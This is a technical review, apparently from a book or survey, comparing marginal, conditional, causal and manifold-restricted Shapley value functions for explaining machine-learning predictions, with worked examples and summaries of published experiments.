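Marginal imputation gives an unused feature no credit, but it also evaluates the model on off-manifold inputs. Suppose that $x_1 = 2$ is known in the running example. Among data points with that value, $x_2$ has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal imputation draws $x_2$ from the whole population, so about 2.3% of the draws fall below −2, which is six conditional standard deviations below the conditional mean. A conditional draw would fall that low about once in a billion times. About 42% of the marginal draws lie more than three conditional standard deviations from 1.6, compared with 0.3% of conditional draws.

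With real features, such inputs can be impossible by definition. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, which record marital status in one column and family relationship in another. If the known marital status is "never married", a marginal draw can copy the relationship "husband" from another row, and the model must then predict the income of a never-married husband. For a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, marginal imputation gave marital status more credit than relationship, while conditional imputation gave them equal credit.

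### Two models that agree on the data

The main argument against marginal expectations runs as follows.

1. Training fits a model to the available data and hardly constrains its output for inputs far from any data point.
2. When known and absent features depend on each other, the marginal expectation averages over such inputs.
3. Two models can therefore agree on every realistic input and still receive different marginal explanations.

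This is a defect only if models that behave identically in use deserve the same explanation.

A pair of such models is easy to construct. Let $f$ be the model from the running example, and let

$$g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, x_2) + 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_1 - x_2 > 3].$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so it exceeds 3 for roughly one data point in a million. A test set of 10,000 points has about a 1% chance of containing even one input on which the models differ.

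When $x_1 = 2$ is known, however, the extra 20 applies whenever $x_2$ falls below −1, which happens in 15.9% of marginal draws. The marginal expectation rises from 2 for $f$ to 5.17 for $g$. In conditional draws it happens about seven times in a million, and the conditional expectation stays at 8.40. The Shapley values at the point $(2, 2)$, where both models predict 10, are:

| Model | $x_1$, marginal | $x_2$, marginal | $x_1$, conditional | $x_2$, conditional |
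|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 3.60 | 5.60 | 4.40 | 4.80 |
| $g$ | 5.19 | 4.01 | 4.40 | 4.80 |

Under marginal imputation, $x_2$ is the more important feature for one model and $x_1$ for the other. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that even a model with no training or test error can have marginal Shapley values far from those of the true function. Someone could therefore also change a model's outputs away from the data so that marginal explanations hide its reliance on a feature.

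Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that if $d$ hidden quantities determine $n$ features almost exactly, the formulas that give the same output on the data form a family with $n(n-d)$ dimensions. For eight measurements that depend on two hidden quantities, the family has 48 dimensions.

### How fitted models extrapolate

The jump of 20 in $g$ is artificial, and the argument would matter little in practice if ordinary models behaved sensibly away from the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) tested whether they do in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a linear function of them plus a little noise. The coefficients were 1 for the first five features and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$,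 whose correlation parameter they set to either 0 or 0.9. They fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear models to 2,000 data points, repeated this 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling a feature's column.

With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

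Hooker and colleagues then lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the sample size. In small samples, even weak correlations made the two features look more important than those with a coefficient of 1. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the correct average rank, counting from the least important feature, was 4, but the estimate never fell below 5 even with 5,000 data points.

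The forests' errors come from how decision trees make predictions. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and the two features are strongly correlated. The data then lie along a diagonal, and the corner with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$ is empty. A rectangle that covers this corner must extend to training points where both features are low or both are high. Some trees therefore predict a low outcome in the corner and others a high one, so the forest's average lies in between. Shuffling $x_2$ moves points from the high end of the diagonal into this corner. Their predictions fall, so $x_2$ seems to matter. Hooker and colleagues found this pattern in forests trained on 200 points.

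Neural networks make a different kind of error. In the same two-feature example, 100 networks trained on separate samples made very similar predictions near the data but diverged away from it. This variation raises the apparent importance of correlated features and makes PD curves unreliable. For both kinds of model, the ICE curves followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data but could depart far from it elsewhere.

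Hooker and colleagues distinguish extrapolation error from another effect of correlation. Shuffling one feature on its own ignores its links with the others even when the true function is known, and whether that is appropriate depends on the application. Extrapolation error is the difference between the importance computed from a fitted model and that computed from the true function. It matters to someone who uses the model to learn about the world. Hooker and colleagues contrast this aim with a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and only summarizes its behaviour. A forest's predictions depend on $x_2$ in the empty corner, so an auditor can correctly report this. The simulations show that marginal summaries can misrepresent the process that generated the data, not that they misrepresent the model.

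As remedies, Hooker and colleagues recommend drawing the shuffled feature's values conditional on the other features, training a new model without the feature's information, or ideally both. In their simulations, these methods ranked the features in the same order. But the methods also reduce the importance of correlated features because the remaining features carry part of the same information, a reason unrelated to extrapolation.

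This complicates their example with real data, a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The comparison cannot show whether the high ranking reflects extrapolation or the low one reflects how well the other features substitute for temperature.

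### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They claim that every non-trivial importance measure based on permutations extrapolates, and they count SHAP, ALE plots and *knockoffs* (artificial copies of the features designed to preserve the correlations among them) as such measures.

Their main alternative first converts every feature to a normal scale, with the median at 0 and extreme values in the tails. It then predicts the feature of interest from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the rows, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original units. The new values stay within the feature's observed range and close to the values predicted from the other features. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new rows follow the same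 distribution as the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation of Hooker and colleagues 50 times with 2,000 data points. For the true function, the importance of $x_1$ is 0.167 when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, its conditional importance is 0.033, below that of the independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5. The restricted method's estimates were close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks but less precise for random forests.

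With unrestricted shuffling, the values for the linear models and neural networks stayed near 0.167, and the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was too high only for the forests. Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these results as errors because they take the conditional importance as the standard. By the marginal standard, 0.167 is correct at any correlation, so the linear models and neural networks made no noticeable extrapolation error. These neural networks, which explained about 99% of the variance on new data, did not show the failure that Hooker and colleagues had found. Extrapolation errors therefore depend on how a model was fitted as well as on its type.

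The evidence against ALE is weaker still. ALE moves each data point only to the ends of its own short interval, and Borgonovo and colleagues note that this keeps the new points close to the data. They base their criticism on importance measures they derived from ALE. One of these averages the squared change in prediction across an interval. That number shrinks towards zero as the intervals get narrower, whatever the model does away from the data, so its failure to match the conditional importance is not evidence of extrapolation. Wide intervals can still move points away from the data, but an analyst can narrow them.

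Their results for house prices are the clearest evidence that extrapolation can ruin an explanation in practice. They used the Boston housing data, which has 13 features for 506 areas, to fit a neural network, a random forest and a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features. On new data, the regression explained 92% of the variance, the network 85% and the forest 80%.

The regression also had by far the worst marginal explanations. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. With restricted shuffling, the increase was only 0.72. For one entry with a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a prediction of 6.0, the property-tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to compute it was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. Products of features stay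 moderate when the features vary together as they did in training, but they can become enormous when the values are mismatched.

Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest. A forest averages observed prices, so it cannot predict a price outside their range. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe the effect on the neural network as low, although highway access was about four times as important under unrestricted shuffling as under restricted shuffling. Highway access and the tax rate are strongly correlated in these data, so their conditional importance would be low even without extrapolation.

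Forests were the worst affected in the simulations but among the least affected here, so the type of model is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide. As a more direct check, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of the predictions used in an explanation with the distribution of predictions for real data, which makes a prediction of minus one million dollars easy to spot.

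### Experiments on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues call the set of realistic inputs the *data manifold* and compare Shapley values computed on and off it. In an experiment on outlier detection, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features. For 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of that point's hidden value, either 0 or 1. For the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual points, detected all the outliers.

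In a correct explanation of an outlier, the five features that break the pattern should have the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Frye and colleagues knew the true distributions and drew from them directly, so errors in estimating the conditional distribution did not affect the results.

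They attribute the failures to the model's uncontrolled behaviour off the data manifold, but the forest may not have made any mistakes. When the known features are 1, about half of the marginal draws set the absent features to 0. The resulting points mix two patterns and are genuine outliers. Marginal imputation therefore compares the outlier being explained with many artificial ones, which blurs the contribution of the five features. The experiment shows that marginal averages are poorly suited to questions about broken correlations, even when the model's output off the data is reasonable.

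In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to train a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD. With so few possible answers, they could compute conditional averages by matching people in the data. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data, agreed with these results, while the marginal values did not. An accurate model should show this agreement, because its conditional expectations match the average outcomes in the data. The finding supports conditional values as a measure of which features carry information about the outcome. But there is no reason to use retrained forests as the standard for judging which answers the original forest relies on.

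Marginal imputation can also make useful features look harmful, as it did with latitude and longitude in the California house prices. Frye and colleagues divided the accuracy of a neural network among its input features. The network classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. One feature received a large negative share with marginal imputation, but every share was positive with conditional imputation. The features include four weights and three lengths, which are closely related, so most mixed rows describe animals that could not exist.

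Frye and colleagues also measured how well each average predicts the model's full output when only some features are known. The table gives the mean squared error, with a learned approximation in place of the exact conditional average.

| Data | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Abalone | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.012 |

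The exact conditional expectation must come out best in this comparison, because it is by definition the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. The table still shows the size of the gap, which is largest for the digits and the abalone. For the digits, marginal imputation combines pixels from different images, and the network can recognize such a mixture only when nearly all the pixels come from the original. The marginal explanations spread faintly over the image, while the conditional explanations clearly show the pen strokes.

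PD curves show a similar loss of accuracy on the data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add up the curves of all features and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions. They prove that the sum of the PD curves is the best additive summary if the features are independent, but not if they are dependent. In the running example, the PD curves add up to $x_1 + 2x_2$ plus a constant, which leaves 17% of the variance of the predictions unexplained. The best sum of single-feature curves leaves less than 1% unexplained. When the features are correlated, the sum of two curved functions can approximate the product $x_1x_2$ almost perfectly on the data, though not elsewhere. The PD curves do not achieve this fit because they give the empty corners too much weight.

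### When behaviour off the data matters

Some users want to know what a model does on inputs that are absent from the training data. An engineer choosing between $f$ and $g$ should prefer $f$, since a faulty sensor or a change in the population could make differences above 3 common. The difference between the models shows up in their marginal Shapley values but not in their conditional ones.

However, the average shows that the models differ somewhere without showing where. An ICE curve is more informative. For a data point with $x_2 = -1$, the curve of $g$ jumps by 20 just above $x_1 = 2$. Hooker and colleagues suggest drawing ICE curves as solid lines only over the range that the data support, so that readers can see which parts are extrapolation. Finding that range requires at least a rough estimate of the conditional distribution.

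An expected shift in the data is also a weaker reason for marginal imputation than it may seem. The marginal expectation describes one shift, in which the known features become independent of the absent ones and nothing else changes. A real shift might instead lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, and the average over the new population would then differ from both the marginal and the conditional average over the old one. Marginal imputation can also create combinations, such as a never-married husband, that no shift would produce except through data-entry errors.

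Another reply is that some models extrapolate predictably. Off-manifold inputs do not distort the explanation of a linear model, because the coefficients estimated from the data determine the prediction everywhere. They can distort it once the regression includes products of features, as the Boston example shows. The reply also depends on precise estimates. If two features are almost identical in the data, their individual coefficients can vary widely from sample to sample while the predictions on realistic inputs barely change.

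Marginal explanations may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the variant that draws each absent feature separately as the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal draws. These ratings are a reason to take readability seriously, but a clear explanation can still rest on untrustworthy predictions.

### Limits of the conditional solution

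Conditional imputation avoids unrealistic inputs only if the analyst knows the conditional distribution, which in practice has to be estimated. Suppose the analyst estimates the correlation in the running example as 0.4 instead of 0.8. Given $x_1 = 2$, they would draw $x_2$ with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.92. About 14% of the draws would fall more than three true conditional standard deviations below the true conditional mean. That is much better than the 42% under marginal imputation, but the extra 20 in $g$ would still raise the estimated conditional expectation by about 0.5. With the correct distribution, it would have no visible effect.

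Even a perfect estimate of the conditional distribution can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen, because that distribution describes which absent values go with the known ones, however rare the known ones are. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proves that changing a model only where data are scarce can substantially change its conditional expectations. In the running example, a value of $x_1$ above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million data points. If $x_1 = 5$ is known, conditional imputation draws $x_2$ from around 4, which fits the correlation. But a model trained on a few thousand points would almost certainly have seen nothing near $(5, 4)$, so its predictions there would be extrapolations too.

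## Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues propose to settle the dispute between marginal and conditional averages by choosing according to the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal Shapley values for understanding a particular model, where the explanation should be *true to the model*, and conditional values for using a model to learn about the process behind the data, where it should be *true to the data*. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

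The labels "explaining the model" and "explaining the data" are slightly misleading, because a conditional Shapley value averages the model's predictions and so also depends on the model. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) therefore says that marginal values explain the model and conditional values explain the model combined with the data.

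### The loan experiment

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked the features for each applicant twice, once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. For each ranking, they reset up to ten features to their average, one after another in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). The log odds fell much further under the marginal ranking.

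The measure of success guaranteed this result. The log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so resetting feature $j$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, whatever else has changed. This amount is also the feature's marginal Shapley value for the log odds. Resetting features in order from the largest marginal value down therefore lowers the log odds as much as possible at every step.

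Take the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$, where the two features have a correlation of 0.8. At the point (1.5, 1) the prediction is 3.5. The marginal Shapley values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.5 and 2, and the conditional ones are 2.3 and 1.2, so only the marginal values rank $x_2$ first. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the prediction by 2, compared with 1.5 for $x_1$.

The result reverses if we measure how closely someone could guess the prediction from one feature alone. The best guess is 3.9 given $x_1 = 1.5$, which is off by 0.4, and 2.8 given $x_2 = 1$, which is off by 0.7. By this measure $x_1$ is the better feature, and the conditional ranking puts it first.

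So the loan experiment illustrates the effect of editing the model's inputs, which is what marginal values describe, but it is not independent evidence for them. It is also a poor guide to advising an applicant. Nobody can reset their age to the average, and someone who closes a few bank accounts may change other entries on the form too.

### The gene experiment

The second experiment uses the model only to find out which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random to act as causes. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise, fitted a lasso, and ranked all the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with marginal values and once with conditional ones. Both rankings found causal genes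 faster than a random order would, and the conditional ranking found more of them than the marginal one.

This measure is not circular, because the 40 causal genes were fixed before anyone fitted a model. But the advantage of conditional values comes from the lasso's mistakes. If the fitted model had equalled the true function, marginal values would have been nonzero for the 40 causal genes and zero for the other 960, so the marginal ranking would have been perfect. The conditional ranking could still have contained errors, because conditional values also give credit to genes that are only correlated with the causal ones.

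A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.8, only one is causal, and the lasso puts a coefficient of 1 on the non-causal gene. At the point (1, 1), the causal gene then gets a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.4, which raises its rank. If the lasso keeps the causal gene instead, the non-causal gene gets the conditional value of 0.4. Conditional values were better on balance in this experiment, but they do not distinguish between these two cases.

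Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the value function. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the *elastic net* adds a penalty on their squares. If two genes are almost identical and need a total weight of 2, the lasso's penalty is the same for coefficients of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 for coefficients of 2 and 0 but only 2 for 1 and 1, so the elastic net tends to split the weight between the genes.

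Marginal values for the elastic net recovered more causal genes than marginal values for the lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged them about as effective as conditional values for the lasso. Calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

A geneticist can therefore get much of the benefit of conditional values by choosing a model that shares weight among correlated genes. This approach doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a lasso already in use, because the elastic net is a different model. The experiment also used a linear outcome and linear models, so it doesn't show whether the approach works for forests or neural networks.

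### Objections to the division

Rozenfeld rejects the idea that marginal and conditional averages each have their own use, and argues that every explanation of a prediction is about its causes, so conditional values are unsuitable for any purpose. Rozenfeld sees the problems with marginal values as practical ones that come from sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often reduce.

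Rozenfeld's own example suggests that this is too optimistic. If the features are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, marginal imputation creates licensed drivers below the legal age. No amount of data can show what a model should predict for a ten-year-old with a licence. The problem goes away only when the goal is to describe the model's formula, which is what Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for.

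Others reject marginal values. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study patients whose genes influence the stage of their disease, and argue that an explanation that accounts for the direction of this influence must also account for the correlation it produces. Taufiq and colleagues and *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* criticize both the marginal and the conditional average. These papers and several others propose alternatives, most of which need information beyond the model and the data.

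### Using a causal graph

In *causal Shapley values*, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, a coalition is worth the average prediction after an intervention that fixes its features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same formula and obtained the marginal expectation. Taufiq and colleagues explain that the results differ because the two groups intervene on different things. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's input fields, which do not affect one another. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so changing one also changes the features it affects.

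Suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the running example. Setting $x_1$ to 1 then raises the average of $x_2$ to 0.8, so the coalition $\{1\}$ has its conditional value of 3.4. Setting $x_2$ to 1 does not affect $x_1$, so the coalition $\{2\}$ has its marginal value of 2. The Shapley values are 2.3 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, the Shapley values are 0.3 and 2.9. If the correlation comes from a common cause, they equal the marginal Shapley values of 1.1 and 2.1.

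The method requires a causal graph of the features and enough data to estimate the effects of interventions without an experiment. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the *do-Shapley value*, which replaces $f(X)$ with the real outcome $Y$ and so does not explain the model.

The *asymmetric Shapley values* of Frye, Rowat and Feige keep the conditional expectation and change the orders in which features become known:

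$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\bigl[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\Pi$ contains only the orders in which every cause comes before its effects, and $S_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Restricting the orders gives up the Symmetry axiom. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the only allowed order starts with $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives 3.4 − 0.8 = 2.6 and $x_2$ receives the remaining 0.6. A cause gets credit for everything it lets us predict about its effects.

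Van de Wiel and colleagues show why someone might want this. In clinical studies, adding genetic data to a model that already contains disease stage often improves its predictions very little, and researchers may conclude that the genes are irrelevant. But genes may act on the outcome through the stage. Their main example has 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They treat the genetic data as a few large groups, each a single player, and allow only orders in which the genes come before the stage.

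With one group of genes $G$, the stage $D$ and one other variable $C$, such as age, the orders that put $G$ before $D$ are $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$. The stage follows $G$ alone in one order and both $G$ and $C$ in the other two, so the coalitions $\{G\}$ and $\{G, C\}$ have weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in its Shapley value. In a simulation, the genes accounted for twice as much of the explained variance as the stage under asymmetric values, but half as much as the stage under symmetric ones. Both cases used the same data, so the reversal comes entirely from the assumed direction.

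Restricting the orders makes little sense with marginal values. In an additive model, a feature makes the same marginal contribution in every order, so the restriction would change nothing. In the running example, the feature that comes last receives the whole joint effect, so the cause $x_1$ would get 0.2 and $x_2$, which it causes, would get 3.

Sun and colleagues see faults in both causal methods. With causal Shapley values, setting $x_2$ to 1 also gives $x_2$ credit for the part of its value that $x_1$ caused. With asymmetric values, $x_1$ always comes first, so it never gets any credit for its joint effects with the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ did not cause.

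Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes along it and leaves the other arrows alone. The credit for an arrow $e$ is its average contribution,

$$\Psi(e) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(E_\pi \cup \{e\})] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(E_\pi)]\bigr),$$

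where $E_\pi$ is the set of arrows that come before $e$, and arrows into a feature must come before arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum over its outgoing arrows.

In the running example, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ receives 1.33, the arrow from $x_1$ to the model receives 1.33, and the arrow from $x_2$ to the model receives 0.53. The total for $x_1$ is 2.67, half of it through $x_2$. The table compares the methods at the point (1, 1).

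| Method | $x_1$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_2$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_1$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | $x_2$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Conditional | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Causal | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Asymmetric | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| DAG-SHAP | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.87 |

The direction of the arrow matters far more here than the choice among the last three methods. Without the product term, DAG-SHAP and asymmetric values agree exactly. Sun and colleagues show that only DAG-SHAP has all four of the properties they require, but they chose the properties with this aim. For instance, they mark marginal values as lacking "causality" because they require a method to count effects that pass from one feature to another, and Janzing and colleagues deliberately exclude those effects.

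Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting correlated features as independent factors, for which the marginal and conditional averages coincide. In the running example, one could replace $x_2$ with the part of it that $x_1$ does not predict, or keep $x_2$ and replace $x_1$ in the same way. At (1, 1), the first version gives $x_1$ a value of 2.7 and the remainder of $x_2$ 0.5, while the second gives $x_2$ a value of 2.9 and the remainder of $x_1$ 0.3. Rewriting the features therefore again requires choosing which one comes first.

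### Staying near the data

Taufiq and colleagues accept the argument that fixing a feature is an intervention, but want to ignore the model's behaviour off the data manifold. Their *manifold-restricted* value function averages only over inputs that fall in a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}].$$

If the intervention is on the model's input fields, the analyst makes marginal draws, discards those outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and averages the predictions for the rest. The method needs a rule to decide which inputs belong to $\mathcal{Z}$, such as a classifier trained to tell real rows from scrambled ones.

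The two models $f$ and $g$ illustrate the benefit. They agree on all realistic inputs and differ only where $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 3. When $x_1 = 2$ is known, the marginal expectation is 2 for $f$ and 5.17 for $g$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most 3, the restricted value is 3.15 for both models.

In the same example, however, narrowing the region to differences of at most 1.9, which still covers about 99.7% of the data, raises the value from 3.15 to 5.45. Two analysts could each choose a region that holds practically all the data and report very different numbers. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger region brings the values closer to the marginal ones, while a smaller region protects better against odd behaviour far from the data.

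One test of the method used the model $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.85 between the features. Restricted values ranked the unused $x_2$ first for 4% of 500 data points, and conditional values did so for more than 30%. A second test changed the model only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Marginal values then ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points, and restricted values did so for about 10%.

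A second test used court records of 6,172 defendants and a model that relied only on race for realistic inputs. On other inputs, the model relied on two made-up features correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values ranked a made-up feature first more often than race, while restricted values ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up feature first.

These results are good evidence that restricted values can expose a model whose outputs someone has altered for inputs outside the data distribution. They are weaker evidence that the values are accurate in general, because Taufiq and colleagues measured accuracy as closeness to the unaltered model's marginal values. Someone who prefers conditional values would not accept that standard.

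*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* multiplies each prediction by the density of the data at the input in question:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

This value function gives a strange prediction little influence if the input is very unlikely. The paper proves that it is the only value function that satisfies the paper's axioms, which include the weaker Dummy axiom and a limit on how much a change in low-density regions can alter the explanation. The method requires an estimate of the density, which the paper obtains by training a classifier to distinguish real data from artificial noise. On a set of photographs, this training took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a model of the conditional expectation.

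However, the Shapley values no longer divide the prediction among the features. In the running example with a baseline of (0, 0), they add up to 0.61, which is the prediction of 4 times the density of 0.152 at the point (1, 1). If a model returned 1 for every input, both features would still receive credit, because the density varies. Taufiq and colleagues give the opposite example, in which the only feature the model uses receives zero. The two features are independent standard normals and the model is $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the factor of the density that depends on $x_1$.

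The paper's own test on photographs has the same problem as the loan experiment. The test removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the falling curve, so a smaller area means a better ranking.

| Quantity that should fall | Density-weighted | Baseline | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Prediction | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

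The density-weighted ranking is best when the measure includes the density, and the baseline ranking is best when it does not.

### Splitting the conditional value

Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional Shapley value and divide it into two parts. When feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$, they first insert its value into the model without updating the remaining absent features $R$. Then they update those features:

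$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]}_{\text{model part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S]}_{\text{dependence part}}.$$

Averaging each part over all feature orderings gives two numbers for every feature. The split requires the conditional distributions but not a causal graph.

| Feature at (1, 1) | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional Shapley value | Marginal Shapley value |
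|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The model part is zero for any feature that the model ignores, so it satisfies the stronger Dummy axiom. However, it differs from the marginal Shapley value, as the table shows. The model parts add up to only 1.2 of the 3.2 units, and neither part alone divides the prediction among the features.

Michiels and colleagues motivate the distinction with one model, $f = x_1$, in two settings. In court, $x_1$ is whether a convict has offended before and $x_2$ is race, and the explanation should show the convict that the model does not use race. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. They argue that obesity deserves some of the credit in this case, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

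The hospital example is an argument for a causal value function. The dependence part would be the same if a high heart rate caused obesity or if a third factor caused both, and in those cases losing weight would not help. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but use conditional values because the causal graph is often unknown. The split shows how much of a conditional value comes from correlation, but not the direction of causation.

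### What a value of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues point out that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends on the value function, although it is often read as proof that the feature does not matter. They add that the inference usually works in one direction only. They prove for causal Shapley values that a feature gets zero if intervening on it never changes the value of any coalition. The other rows of the table follow from the Dummy axiom in the same way.

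| Value function | A feature certainly receives zero if |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal | the model does not use it |
| Conditional | the model does not use it and it is independent of the other features |
| Causal | intervening on it never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is fixed |
| Density-weighted | neither the prediction nor the density changes with it |

The reverse inference fails in every row because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, in the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, $x_1$ has a conditional Shapley value of zero at the point (0.2, 0.9). Learning $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the expected prediction by 0.52, and learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction by the same amount.

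A nonzero value can also mislead. In one simulation, Raskutti and colleagues built chains of three features in which each feature causes the next and only the last affects the outcome directly. SAGE gave credit to the earlier features, although they add nothing once the last one is known. Replacing the average over coalitions with the minimum removed this credit, but it also gave zero to all features that matter only in pairs. Whether crediting the earlier features is an error depends on the question. They are useless to someone who already has the last one, but a geneticist looking for causes would want to find them.

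### What to report

According to Sarpong and Commey, a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined. Their ten-item checklist for studies that use such explanations includes stating the value function, the baseline or background sample, the number of samples and the known failure modes that apply.

Such a statement can be short, as in a credit-risk example that lists a boosted tree model with 14 features, a marginal value function with 1,000 background rows, and an exact algorithm. The statement also warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so that marginal values "underattribute" their joint effect. The correlation is worth reporting, but calling the effect underattributed assumes some standard other than the marginal one.

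For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal values by default, and also discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is a function of another. Marginal values are a sensible default for describing a model because they don't require estimating a conditional distribution. The alternatives require more disclosure, since a reader can't interpret causal, asymmetric or edge-based values without the causal graph, or restricted values without the region $\mathcal{Z}$. For conditional values, the reader needs the full list of features in the explanation, because the credit each feature receives depends on that list.

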